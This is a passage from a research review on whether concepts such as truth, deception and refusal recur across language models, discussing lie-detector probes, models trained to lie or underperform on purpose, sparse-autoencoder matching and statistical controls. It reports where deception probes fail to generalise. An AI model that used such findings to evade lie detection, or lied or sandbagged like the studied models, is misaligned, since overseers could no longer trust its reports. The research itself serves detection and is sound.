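The narrow core seems the better starting point for comparing models because it requires judging a model's beliefs but not its aims. It also fits most existing research. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) observes that researchers often present probes as deception detectors although their training data effectively make them lie detectors. Smith and colleagues suggest that a detector of known falsehoods could still help find strategic deception if researchers asked the model follow-up questions and applied the detector to the answers. John could likewise have asked Mary directly whether she saw Valentino last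 night.

### Why good examples are scarce

Measuring coverage requires cases that clearly belong to the core. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough clear cases of strategic deception, because many apparent examples have another explanation.

A model can give wrong answers by reflex. Researchers previously fine-tuned a model to answer incorrectly whenever the user's name was Alice. The model had probably learned to respond to the name, much as an opossum plays dead when threatened, without representing what Alice would believe.

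A false statement can also be a performance. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model guards a secret facility and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its posture and steady gaze, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably send prompts like those in MASK, it very often named an AI safety researcher.

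The prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. When they asked Gemini to stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the MASK characters and gave its real identity, but they found it very difficult to get it to stop claiming to be Qwen. If Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, the claim was an honest error and belongs to neither core.

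The narrow core avoids only some of these difficulties, because a model can also state a falsehood by reflex or after its beliefs have changed, without recognising that it is false. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide things, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to deny. One such model was supposed to believe that its user was male, but on new tasks where gender was relevant, it assumed a male user only 49 per cent of the time. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained for the same purpose used the intended gender 60 and 78 per cent of the time.

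For their own lying models, Cooney and colleagues kept only transcripts whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. This makes the labels more reliable, but they acknowledge that it is circular, since a lie can enter the test set only if another method can already detect it.

### Three findings that look alike

Reports that "deception probes generalise" can refer to three different experiments.

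| Finding | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe works in each model | A new probe in every model | The same model |
| A probe generalises across kinds of deception | One model, one kind of deception | The same model, another kind |
| A probe transfers between models | One model | Another model, through a map or shared coordinates |

Transfer is the most direct test of recurrence because it checks whether a direction in one model has the same function in another. A recipe that works in every model is relevant only if all the models are tested on the same cases, including near misses. Generalisation within one model is not evidence about any other model, but it helps in deciding what might recur, since a probe that detects only one kind of lie hardly represents deception in general.

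#### A recipe that works in each model

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied how models represent true and false statements. They used six sets of simple statements on topics such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and then inserted "not" to make a negated version of each. They recorded a model's activations at the last token of each statement and approximated them as

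*a* ≈ topic average + τ*t*<sub>G</sub> + τ*pt*<sub>P</sub>

Here τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction *t*<sub>G</sub> points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, while *t*<sub>P</sub> does so only for affirmative statements and points from true to false for negated ones.

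This model explains why earlier truth probes failed on negated statements. For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is 2(*t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>), so a difference in means computed from them alone points along *t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>. For negated statements, the difference is 2(*t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>). The gap in the probe's score between true and false negated statements is therefore

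2(*t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>) · (*t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>) = 2(|*t*<sub>G</sub>|² − |*t*<sub>P</sub>|²)

If the two directions are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe does not separate true from false. In Llama 3 8B, by contrast, *t*<sub>G</sub> separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98.

Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and called the result universal. But they fitted the directions separately in each model and did not transfer any from one model to another. They also note that other kinds of statement might reveal further directions that differ between models. Newer models have since surpassed all six.

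A truth direction is also not a deception feature. In most of these tests, the model only read a statement that someone else had written. To identify a case of the narrow core, researchers must also know that the model itself asserted the statement.

Later probes contrast a model's activations under different instructions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) paired factual statements with instructions to be either honest or deceptive, and trained a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. They reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the probe's threshold. With the correction, the figure was 73.2 per cent.

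Cooney and colleagues then trained this probe and two other detectors separately for each of 31 open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. One was a probe that reads the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?". The other used the probabilities of yes and no answers to 50 unrelated questions. They tested the detectors on about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, given under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, and used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The detectors were generally more accurate on more capable models. Rank correlations between capability and accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across these three detectors and a fourth, a language model that judged the written reasoning.

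They also tested 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as deliberate underperformance in mathematics. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
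| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-based probe still ranked most lies above most honest answers, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance because the threshold, set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers, was evidently in the wrong place for these models. The judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected the transcripts by that reasoning, which favoured the judge.

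The results for prompted lies are good evidence that the recipes do not depend on one model family. But the results for trained lies provide little evidence about differences between families, because all 13 models are versions of two closely related Qwen models.

Liars' Bench, a dataset by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), covers several models and several kinds of lie. According to Cooney and colleagues' summary of its findings, activation probes and detectors based on answer probabilities had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of the settings. In one, the model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. In another, harmful intent leads it to choose a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, the model claims the opposite of its established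 description of itself.

The data cover all three of these settings for the Llama model, only the false self-description for Gemma, and only the two settings that involve harm for Mistral and Qwen. A difference between the scores for Gemma and Mistral could therefore come from the models or from the kinds of lie.

Probes could score perfectly in every model and still measure different things. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model must report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and reversed to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those cases may track either one. With a rival, they are opposites, so the same probe's AUROC for one equals 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

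Jayabahu trained two probes in Llama 3.1 8B on slightly different wordings of the prompt. Both were 100 per cent accurate on new ally cases. On the same rival cases, their AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986, so the first almost always tracked the required answer and the second tracked the truth. The prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may have read a retained copy of it rather than a belief. Still, if changing the wording can do this within one model, applying one recipe to two models could easily produce a truth probe in one and an obedience probe in the other, and the rival cases are the near misses needed to tell them apart.

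#### Generalisation within one model

Bürger and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained on simple statements could detect lies in conversation. Llama 3 8B generated all the answers, including the lies, in 26 role-playing scenarios, such as selling a house with termites. The researchers ran each scenario with and without an incentive to lie, and one of them sorted the 208 answers by hand. The classifier was 94 per cent accurate on the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. On 18 ambiguous lies, such as admitting to the termites but playing them down, it was 59 per cent accurate.

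Because the model mostly lied when it had an incentive, the classifier might have detected the incentive rather than the lie. To test this, Bürger and colleagues checked the honest answers the model gave despite an incentive. The classifier was right about 82 per cent of them, but there were only six, so the check is weak.

How well a truth direction generalises also depends on the task and the instructions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of arithmetic problem reached an AUROC of 0.96 on factual questions with no special instructions, while a probe trained on another kind generalised poorly. Telling the model to assess the truth sometimes improved generalisation, but not to harder tasks.

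Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, conclude that deception is not a single target for detectors. Their best single probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing a different probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is inflated because they chose those probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggest that the gain is achievable when the type is known in advance. The choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance.

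Smith and colleagues expected something like this. They doubt that reflexes and simple forms of deception share a mechanism, and point out that a behavioural pattern need not have an internal feature behind it. A chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, because its search finds each one separately. As with refusal, a model could meet the wider core definition without a single feature for it.

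#### Transfer between models

Sadeghi and Becker found that probes kept most of their accuracy when carried over between models, which is encouraging for the narrow core because truthfulness was one of their two concepts. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) gives a less favourable result for a different kind of probe. It scores attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, by how well each one indicates whether a model is being truthful to a text it has been given. Scores carried from Vicuna-7B to Mistral-7B had a correlation of only 0.10 with Mistral's own scores. Rotating the probes' weights to match raised the correlation to 0.31, still lower than the correlation between related models.

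That correlation is hard to interpret. The rotation was fitted to the probe weights of both models, which could make the correlation too high. It also paired heads by position, which could make the correlation too low, because a head in one model has no built-in counterpart in the other.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested lies more directly in three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. He described each activation by its cosines with the activations for 48 neutral prompts. These cosines give every model the same 48 coordinates and, as in representational similarity analysis, don't change when the activations are rotated. He then trained a probe on one model's honest and false answers about 24 facts and applied it to another model. The AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 and averaged 0.933. The average fell to 0.821 when the models also lied in a different kind of game from the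 one used in training.

The lying prompts were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts. The AUROC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87 to 0.90, but from Qwen to Phi-3 it fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The probe still separated the two groups, but in reverse, so it was responding strongly to something about the prompts other than lying. Nyoma treats the Phi-3 result as unresolved.

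Within Qwen, he also tried to make the model lie by adding the difference between lying and honest activations. None of eight attempts produced a plausible false answer, and none of eight attempts to restore the truth by subtracting the difference succeeded. The evidence for transfer therefore covers only what researchers can read from activations. For refusal, by contrast, a direction carried over from one model to another changed behaviour. The experiments also tested the transfer of probes only for false statements, not for omissions or misleading truths, so they leave open whether a feature for the wider core of deception recurs across models.

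## Can features be matched without defining the concept first?

The studies of refusal and deception all begin with a concept that somebody chose. Researchers can instead look first for units in two models that respond to the same text, then ask what those units represent. This could reveal shared features that nobody thought to look for. The method works without a definition but still needs units to compare, which usually come from sparse autoencoders.

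### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

The simplest method uses two existing dictionaries. Researchers run the same text through both models, record how active each latent is on every token, and correlate every latent in one dictionary with every latent in the other. They then pair each latent with its best match. The models can have different widths and axes because the method compares the latents' activity on text rather than their vectors.

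Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to several pairs of language models. They used only models that split text into the same tokens, so they could correlate activity token by token. For two Pythia models, they used about 30,000 tokens of web text. They dropped pairs of latents that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five most activating tokens shared no keyword, and cases where several latents had the same partner. About 20 per cent of the pairs typically remained.

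Lan and colleagues then tested whether the remaining latents have a similar arrangement in both models. They used SVCCA, which drops the directions along which each of two sets of vectors varies least, then finds combinations of the remaining dimensions that correlate as strongly as possible between the two sets. The score is the average of these correlations, so the maximum is 1. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the decoder directions of the paired latents scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs.

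Representational similarity analysis gave only 0.195 for the same layers, though this was also far above the score for random pairs. The two methods can disagree because SVCCA ignores any stretching of a space, while representational similarity analysis compares distances, which stretching changes. Distances may also contain little information here, because most decoder directions in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly at right angles, and so about equally far apart.

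In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared the same two Gemma models in more detail. Agreement peaked in the middle layers, at 0.73 for SVCCA and 0.22 for representational similarity analysis. SVCCA fell to about 0.35 in early layers. They also compared groups of latents for related words. Latents for nature and people together scored 0.63, but latents for countries and people together scored only 0.03, below the 0.13 for shuffled pairs. They suggest that the models rarely associate countries with people. However, one comparison matched layer 10 with layer 10 and the other matched layer 10 with layer 19, which could also explain the difference.

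Both studies show that the paired latents are arranged similarly, which random pairing can't explain. But the filters in the 2024 study kept only pairs that already shared a top keyword. Its result therefore means that latents for the same words are arranged similarly in the two models, and it doesn't show what the other 80 per cent of the latents do.

### Different seeds give different latents

The 20 per cent does not measure the share of features that two models have in common. Paulo and Belrose (2025) show why in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same layer of one model, Pythia-160m, using the same data in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed.

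Both dictionaries describe the same activations, so Paulo and Belrose could compare their vectors directly. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the latents met this standard. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, 30 per cent did.

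Adding more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The latent assigned to it in another dictionary responded to single characters or short fragments inside longer words.

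The overlap also depends on how researchers train the dictionaries. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Earlier work found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared in GPT-2, but it used smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder.

The dictionaries in this experiment were trained on the same model, so every missing match came from differences between the dictionaries. When a latent in one model has no match in another, the second model may still have the feature, and a dictionary trained with a different seed might have found it. A strong match is better evidence than a missing one, because the choice of seed is unlikely to make two unrelated latents respond to the same text. But the percentage of latents that match between one pair of dictionaries depends on the dictionaries as well as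 the models.

Researchers can set a baseline for matches between models by training two dictionaries on the same model, with different random seeds, and measuring how well those match. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3-1.7B in *SharedSAE*. The median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.77 within the model and 0.45 between different models. The 0.45 should therefore be compared with 0.77 rather than 1, although the 0.77 comes from only one pair of seeds.

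A shared random seed can also make dictionaries look too similar. Paulo and Belrose learned that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped other researchers match latents between adjacent layers. Lan and colleagues also used Gemma Scope dictionaries. The shared seed probably matters less between models of different widths, because their initial vectors have different numbers of entries, but comparing only one dictionary per model can't rule out an effect.

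### Training one dictionary for several models

Researchers can avoid matching altogether by training one dictionary on several models at once. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each model its own encoder and decoder but adds the encoders' outputs together. For two models, the common list of latent activations is

*z* = encoder₁(*h*₁) + encoder₂(*h*₂)

and each decoder rebuilds its own model's activations from *z*. Latent 3041 now has a decoder direction in both models, so no matching is necessary. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to compare a model with a further-trained version of itself.

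The weakness is that *z* always contains information from both models. If only the first model's encoder detects a concept, the second model's decoder can still use it. Dhimoila and colleagues tested this with image models by scoring how well the concepts matched between models. The crosscoder scored 0.794 with the summed outputs but 0.000 when each encoder worked alone, so the apparent agreement came entirely from the summing.

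SharedSAE is designed to work when only one model is running. Ognev and colleagues trained it on four base models with between one and two billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models come from different families and split text into tokens differently. For example, one may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". A program therefore extends each piece of text until all four models have a token ending at the same point, and uses each model's activations at the last token of the piece. The training data contained about 4 million such positions from English educational web pages.

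The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at each position. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, as in a crosscoder, but the models keep their own activation strengths and agree only on which latents are active. To select these, the method divides each model's list of latent activations *a* by its length and adds the results:

selection score of latent *i* = *a*₁(*i*)/|*a*₁| + *a*₂(*i*)/|*a*₂| + *a*₃(*i*)/|*a*₃| + *a*₄(*i*)/|*a*₄|

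The 128 latents with the highest scores are active in all four models. Dividing each model's activations by their length matters because the models' activations differ in size by up to a thousand times. Without this step, Gemma contributed 93 per cent of the total. Suppose two models have activations of (300, 400, 0) and (0, 3, 4) over three latents, and two latents can be active. Adding the raw numbers gives (300, 403, 4), which selects the first two latents, and the second model has almost no effect. Dividing by the lengths, 500 and 5, before adding gives (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), which selects the second and third latents.

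Training also requires each model's latent activations to reconstruct the activations of the other three. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model selects the latents without the others, so each encoder learns to work alone.

#### How well the models agree

When each model selected its own latents, SharedSAE explained an average of 80.3 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate dictionaries. The median correlation of a latent's activity between two models was 0.785, compared with 0.428 for separate dictionaries matched afterwards on the same text. A correlation of 0.785 is about as high as that between two separate dictionaries for the same model.

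At an average position, all four models independently selected the same 59 of their 128 latents, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The agreement was only slightly weaker on Wikipedia, which was not in the training data, with a median correlation of 0.72. Ognev and colleagues also labeled 90 latents separately for each model, using the texts that most activated the latent in that model and without looking at the other labels. For 88 of them, all four labels described the same concept. However, most of the 90 came from a pool already selected for wide use and high correlation between models.

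The models agree less on what the latents do. Ognev and colleagues gave labelled latents an input score, for how well a latent detects a pattern in text, and an output score, for how well it makes a model produce that pattern. The correlation between models averaged only 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. They also added latents to the activations and recorded the 30 tokens that each latent promoted most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19. This probably underestimates the similarity, because a latent for geological strata promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Steering with that latent worked in all four models, but steering with a latent that detects the names of months worked in none of them.

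Ognev and colleagues also searched for 13 families of concepts reported in earlier interpretability research. They wrote eight pairs of contrasting texts for each family. A latent passed only if it distinguished the texts in the expected direction in all four models and its strongest activations on other text confirmed the concept. Most candidates failed, some because they tracked a related topic instead. The six that passed include latents for positive judgments, conjecture and hypothetical uses of "would". A latent for negative feeling appeared in the tests for both moral wrongdoing and distress, so the common category seems to be broader than either concept.

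These failures show that a dictionary can match well across models without containing a latent for a concept that researchers care about. The models may still have the features, because the test accepted only single latents and a concept may be spread over several.

#### Does training impose the agreement?

SharedSAE may find common latents because its training rewards them. Ognev and colleagues accept this objection for two of their three criteria, that models select the same latents and that the latents' activity is correlated. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the requirement that models rebuild each other's activations lowered the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698. Another method, SPARC, had a median correlation of 0.94 when its models selected latents together. The median was zero when each model selected latents separately, mainly because the models then used very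 different numbers of latents.

One reply is that training never directly rewards agreement in meaning. The more important reply is that the original models could not adapt to a model added later, because Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary, including the original models' encoders and decoders, and trained only the new model's encoder and decoder.

| Model added later | Relation to the original models | Variance explained, relative to its own separate dictionary |
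|---|---|---|
| Each original model in turn | Left out while the other three were trained | 97.9% on average |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Uses a different kind of attention in three of every four blocks | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Further-trained version of one of them | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | Comes from another developer | 101.0% |

Models that were left out and added later also matched the others as closely as if they had been included from the start, with a median correlation of 0.785, so the dictionary isn't tailored to one particular set of four models. This only partly answers the objection, because the new encoder still learns from the latents that the original models select. Training it resembles training thousands of probes at once. The result shows that the new model contains the information needed to predict these latents, and that the latents account for most of its activations.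 A dictionary trained on the new model alone might still sort the same text differently.

A simpler method, which Ognev and colleagues included for comparison, provides better evidence on this point. They fitted a linear map from Gemma's activations to Qwen's, without any reference to latents, and then used Qwen's existing encoder, from a dictionary trained without Gemma. The median correlation with the remaining models was still 0.72, so most of the agreement remains without an encoder trained to produce it. But the reconstruction was much worse, at 69 per cent of what Gemma's own dictionary achieved, so the map lost much of the information in Gemma's activations.

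Attaching a network with random weights would be a useful further control. Even random weights preserve some information about the input word, so such a network might match the latents that detect single words. Only agreement beyond that level would be evidence of features the models had learned.

### Maps between whole activation spaces

Researchers can also study a linear map between two models directly, without a dictionary. One test of such a map is stitching. Researchers run text or images through the early layers of one network, pass the activations through a learned map, and feed the result into the later layers of another network. If the combination still performs well, the later layers can use what the early layers produced. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) traces stitching to a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi, who found that the early layers of image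 networks were more interchangeable than the later ones.

Researchers can use the same kind of map to transfer a steering vector. Suppose the map from model A to model B is *h*<sub>B</sub> ≈ *Wh*<sub>A</sub> + *b*, where *W* is a matrix and *b* a constant vector. If we steer model A by adding α*v* to its activations, the map gives

*W*(*h*<sub>A</sub> + α*v*) + *b* = (*Wh*<sub>A</sub> + *b*) + α*Wv*

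so the corresponding steering vector in model B is *Wv*, and *b* drops out. Lan and colleagues suggest that similar feature spaces would make such transfers possible, but their experiments don't test it. Bosco and Srinivasan's transfer of a refusal direction from Llama 3.1 to Falcon-Mamba is a recent example of one that worked.

Ognev and colleagues used their shared dictionary for a kind of stitching. They encoded text with one model, decoded it with another model's decoder, and inserted the result into the second model. They measured success on a scale where 0 means next-word prediction is no better than with constant average activations, and 1 means it is as good as normal. The mixed versions scored 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for each model's own latents. However, mixing roughly doubled the divergence from the normal predictions, so the predictions changed more than these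 scores suggest.

In a separate test, the shared latents of one model explained 72.6 per cent of the variance in another model's activations, while a direct linear map explained 61.0 per cent. So a single linear map misses some of what two models have in common.

A map produces a vector *Wv* for every vector *v*, even if model B has no feature like *v*, so researchers need to test what *Wv* does and compare it with random directions. A map that translates well also doesn't necessarily match individual concepts. When Dhimoila and colleagues trained dictionaries to translate between image models, the dictionaries scored 0.73 for translation but only 0.22 for matching concepts.

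### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If all networks came to represent the world in the same way, matching would be much easier to justify. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that this is happening. It reports that as vision and language models grow, they measure the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways. It suggests that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. If a strong form of this hypothesis were true, features would be natural kinds, and researchers could discover them by matching instead of defining them.

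Koepke and colleagues re-examined the main evidence. The original study used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture and its caption, it found the 10 other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to the picture and the 10 other captions that a language model placed nearest to the caption. The score is the average share of those 10 pictures whose own captions were among the 10 captions. Koepke and colleagues' version gave a score of 0.135, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

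With only 1,024 pairs, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Two models might both place a car next to the only other car in the set, even though one groups cars by pose and the other by make. Koepke and colleagues therefore searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs. The score for 10 neighbours fell to 0.008, and the score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

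Finding the same 10 neighbours among 15 million is a much harder test, and 0.008 is still far above chance. The added difficulty can't fully explain the fall, though, because models trained on the same type of data showed no such collapse. Agreement between vision and language models did stay stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The two kinds of model seem to agree on broad categories, such as what counts as a car, but to organise the cases within each category differently.

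The earlier paper *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that agreement on close neighbours survives a statistical correction, while global agreement mostly does not. Koepke and colleagues point out that among about 1,000 items, even close neighbours reflect only broad categories. The agreement that survived may therefore also be coarse.

The evidence for a trend towards convergence is also weaker than it first seemed. Koepke and colleagues found that the gains from stronger language models shrink with the larger collection and level off for recent models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models have similar representations but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the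 underlying events Huh and colleagues describe are not a representation, so representations can't converge on them.

Most of this criticism concerns comparisons between vision and language. It doesn't count against finding common features in two language models, which learn from similar text. But the similar text also explains their agreement more simply than a common model of reality does. Koepke and colleagues' results also suggest that we shouldn't expect agreement on broad categories to extend to fine distinctions.

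### What a match leaves open

We can't tell from correlation which concept two matched latents share. Suppose the latents have the categories from the invented example of models A and B. Both categories include refusals, but one also includes statements of inability and the other also includes cautious but complete answers. Each latent is either on or off. The table shows their correlation in two collections of text.

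| | Collection 1 | Collection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90 | 90 |
| Statements of inability | 10 | 90 |
| Cautious but complete answers | 10 | 90 |
| All passages | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Correlation between the latents | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The latents behave the same way in both collections, but their correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.50 because the second collection has more cases where they differ. Ordinary text contains few near misses for most concepts, so latents can easily correlate highly despite differences like this one. Detecting these differences would require a test set with enough near misses, which nobody can build without first defining the concept.

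A related difficulty in philosophy is the disjunction problem. If a state occurs when either A or B is present, it might represent A and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "A or B". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis can't resolve this, because they only record what varies together. The paper suggests that a better version of the hypothesis would analyse how a system uses its representations in tasks.

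Researchers who match features first often bring in definitions later. Lan and colleagues used lists of keywords to pick out latents for emotions or countries, and Ognev and colleagues wrote contrasting texts for their targeted search. Studies that start with definitions can still find something unexpected. Wilam began with a fixed list of 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs and measured how much of each model's circuitry was specific to each construct. The constructs ranked similarly in the two models, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.67. Qwen also used much the same neurons for nine Rust keywords concerned with types and traits, a grouping that isn't visible in the code itself.

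But matching can reveal concepts that a list of constructs leaves out. One SharedSAE latent responds to phrases about four-year terms, which hardly anyone would have thought to look for. The labels based on Qwen, Llama and OLMo describe it as a four-year term or a similar duration, while the label based on Gemma mentions elections. The models may have slightly different categories, or the labels may emphasise different examples. To find out, someone has to decide whether a four-year drought and a two-year term in office should count as examples of the concept, and then run both through all four models.

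## What would show that two models have the same feature?

Researchers may say two models have the same feature because two latents respond to the same text, a probe works in both models, or steering has a similar effect in each. These findings support different claims. We can separate five such claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Presence: each model has a direction or latent that meets the definition | High coverage and low excess on one set of cases, clearly better than controls achieve |
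| Detection: it picks out the concept in new data | Similar coverage and excess, at the same threshold, on cases from other sources |
| Relations: the concept is related to other concepts in the same way | Similarity tables that agree even when each model reads different texts |
| Effects: intervening on it changes behaviour in the same way | Steering and ablation that change the same behaviours by similar amounts and leave the same ones alone |
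| Computation: the same process produces it and uses it | A step-by-step account of both models that correctly predicts what happens when researchers edit either one |

Each claim can hold while the next one fails. A truth direction computed from affirmative statements can be present in every model, separating the true ones from the false ones, and still fail to detect truth in negated statements. Detection doesn't guarantee matching relations either. The two Gemma models that Son, Rathore and colleagues compared have latents that respond to the same words for countries and people, but the arrangement of those latents was no more similar than expected by chance, perhaps partly because the layers did not correspond.

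Two features can match in their relations but not in their effects. Suppose we copy a network and change the copy's later layers so that they ignore one direction in an earlier layer. The activations at the earlier layer are the same in both networks, so every probe and similarity table computed from them agrees. But steering along that direction changes only the original's answers. In a milder case, the 1,036 concept vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues had nearly identical geometry in three models that reacted quite differently to steering.

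A refusal direction transferred from Llama 3.1 to Falcon-Mamba had about as much effect as Falcon-Mamba's own direction. But Falcon-Mamba has no attention, so the two models can't compute the feature through exactly the same steps.

### Why finding a direction proves little

Applying a definition to any network will nearly always produce a direction that fits. Subtracting one average from another always gives a vector, and a probe has even more freedom. In a space of *d* dimensions, some direction perfectly separates any two groups totalling at most *d* + 1 examples, unless the examples are specially aligned. With 64 prompts and 2,048 dimensions, a probe can therefore fit its training labels perfectly even if the labels are random.

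Testing on new cases solves this problem for a single probe, but not for a search through thousands of latents. Suppose the test has five refusals and five near misses, and a latent's scores are random. The chance that all five refusals score higher than every near miss is 1 in 252, so about 65 of 16,384 such latents would pass. With ten cases of each kind, the expected number falls to 0.09.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple probe of the model's activations still predicted better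 than chance whether film reviews were positive.

Random weights still preserve some information about the input, so researchers should run their whole procedure on an untrained copy of each model and count only the improvement over that copy. Correcting for the number of tests is not enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies the harder cases as effects that are large compared with chance but not with a randomised network. It also suggests resetting only some blocks, or using partly trained models, to find out where the information comes from.

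Comparisons that use sparse autoencoders also need a control with randomised models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on randomised versions of those models. In many settings, latents from the randomised and trained models had similar scores for how well labels explained them. Latents with convincing labels in two models may therefore reflect the text that both models processed.

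For steering, the natural control is a random direction of the same length. If researchers try *m* random directions and none has as large an effect as the feature, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/(*m* + 1), so they need at least 19 directions to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. Random mixtures of real activations are a stricter control than directions picked uniformly from the whole space, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a uniformly picked direction mostly points where they hardly vary.

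Comparing mismatched concepts tests whether a similarity between models is specific to the concept. If a map carries model A's refusal vector into model B, the result should be closer to B's refusal vector than to B's vectors for related concepts, such as inability, disagreement or bad news. The test would be too easy to pass if it used only unrelated concepts, such as geology.

A probe may also rely on a surface cue that goes with the concept. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can achieve without the concept, by training a second probe on labels that have nothing to do with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

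selectivity = accuracy on the concept − accuracy on the control labels

Researchers can design the control labels around a particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every activation at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position is the only cue that still helps predict them. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For refusal, a similar control could shuffle labels among responses that open with the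 same words.

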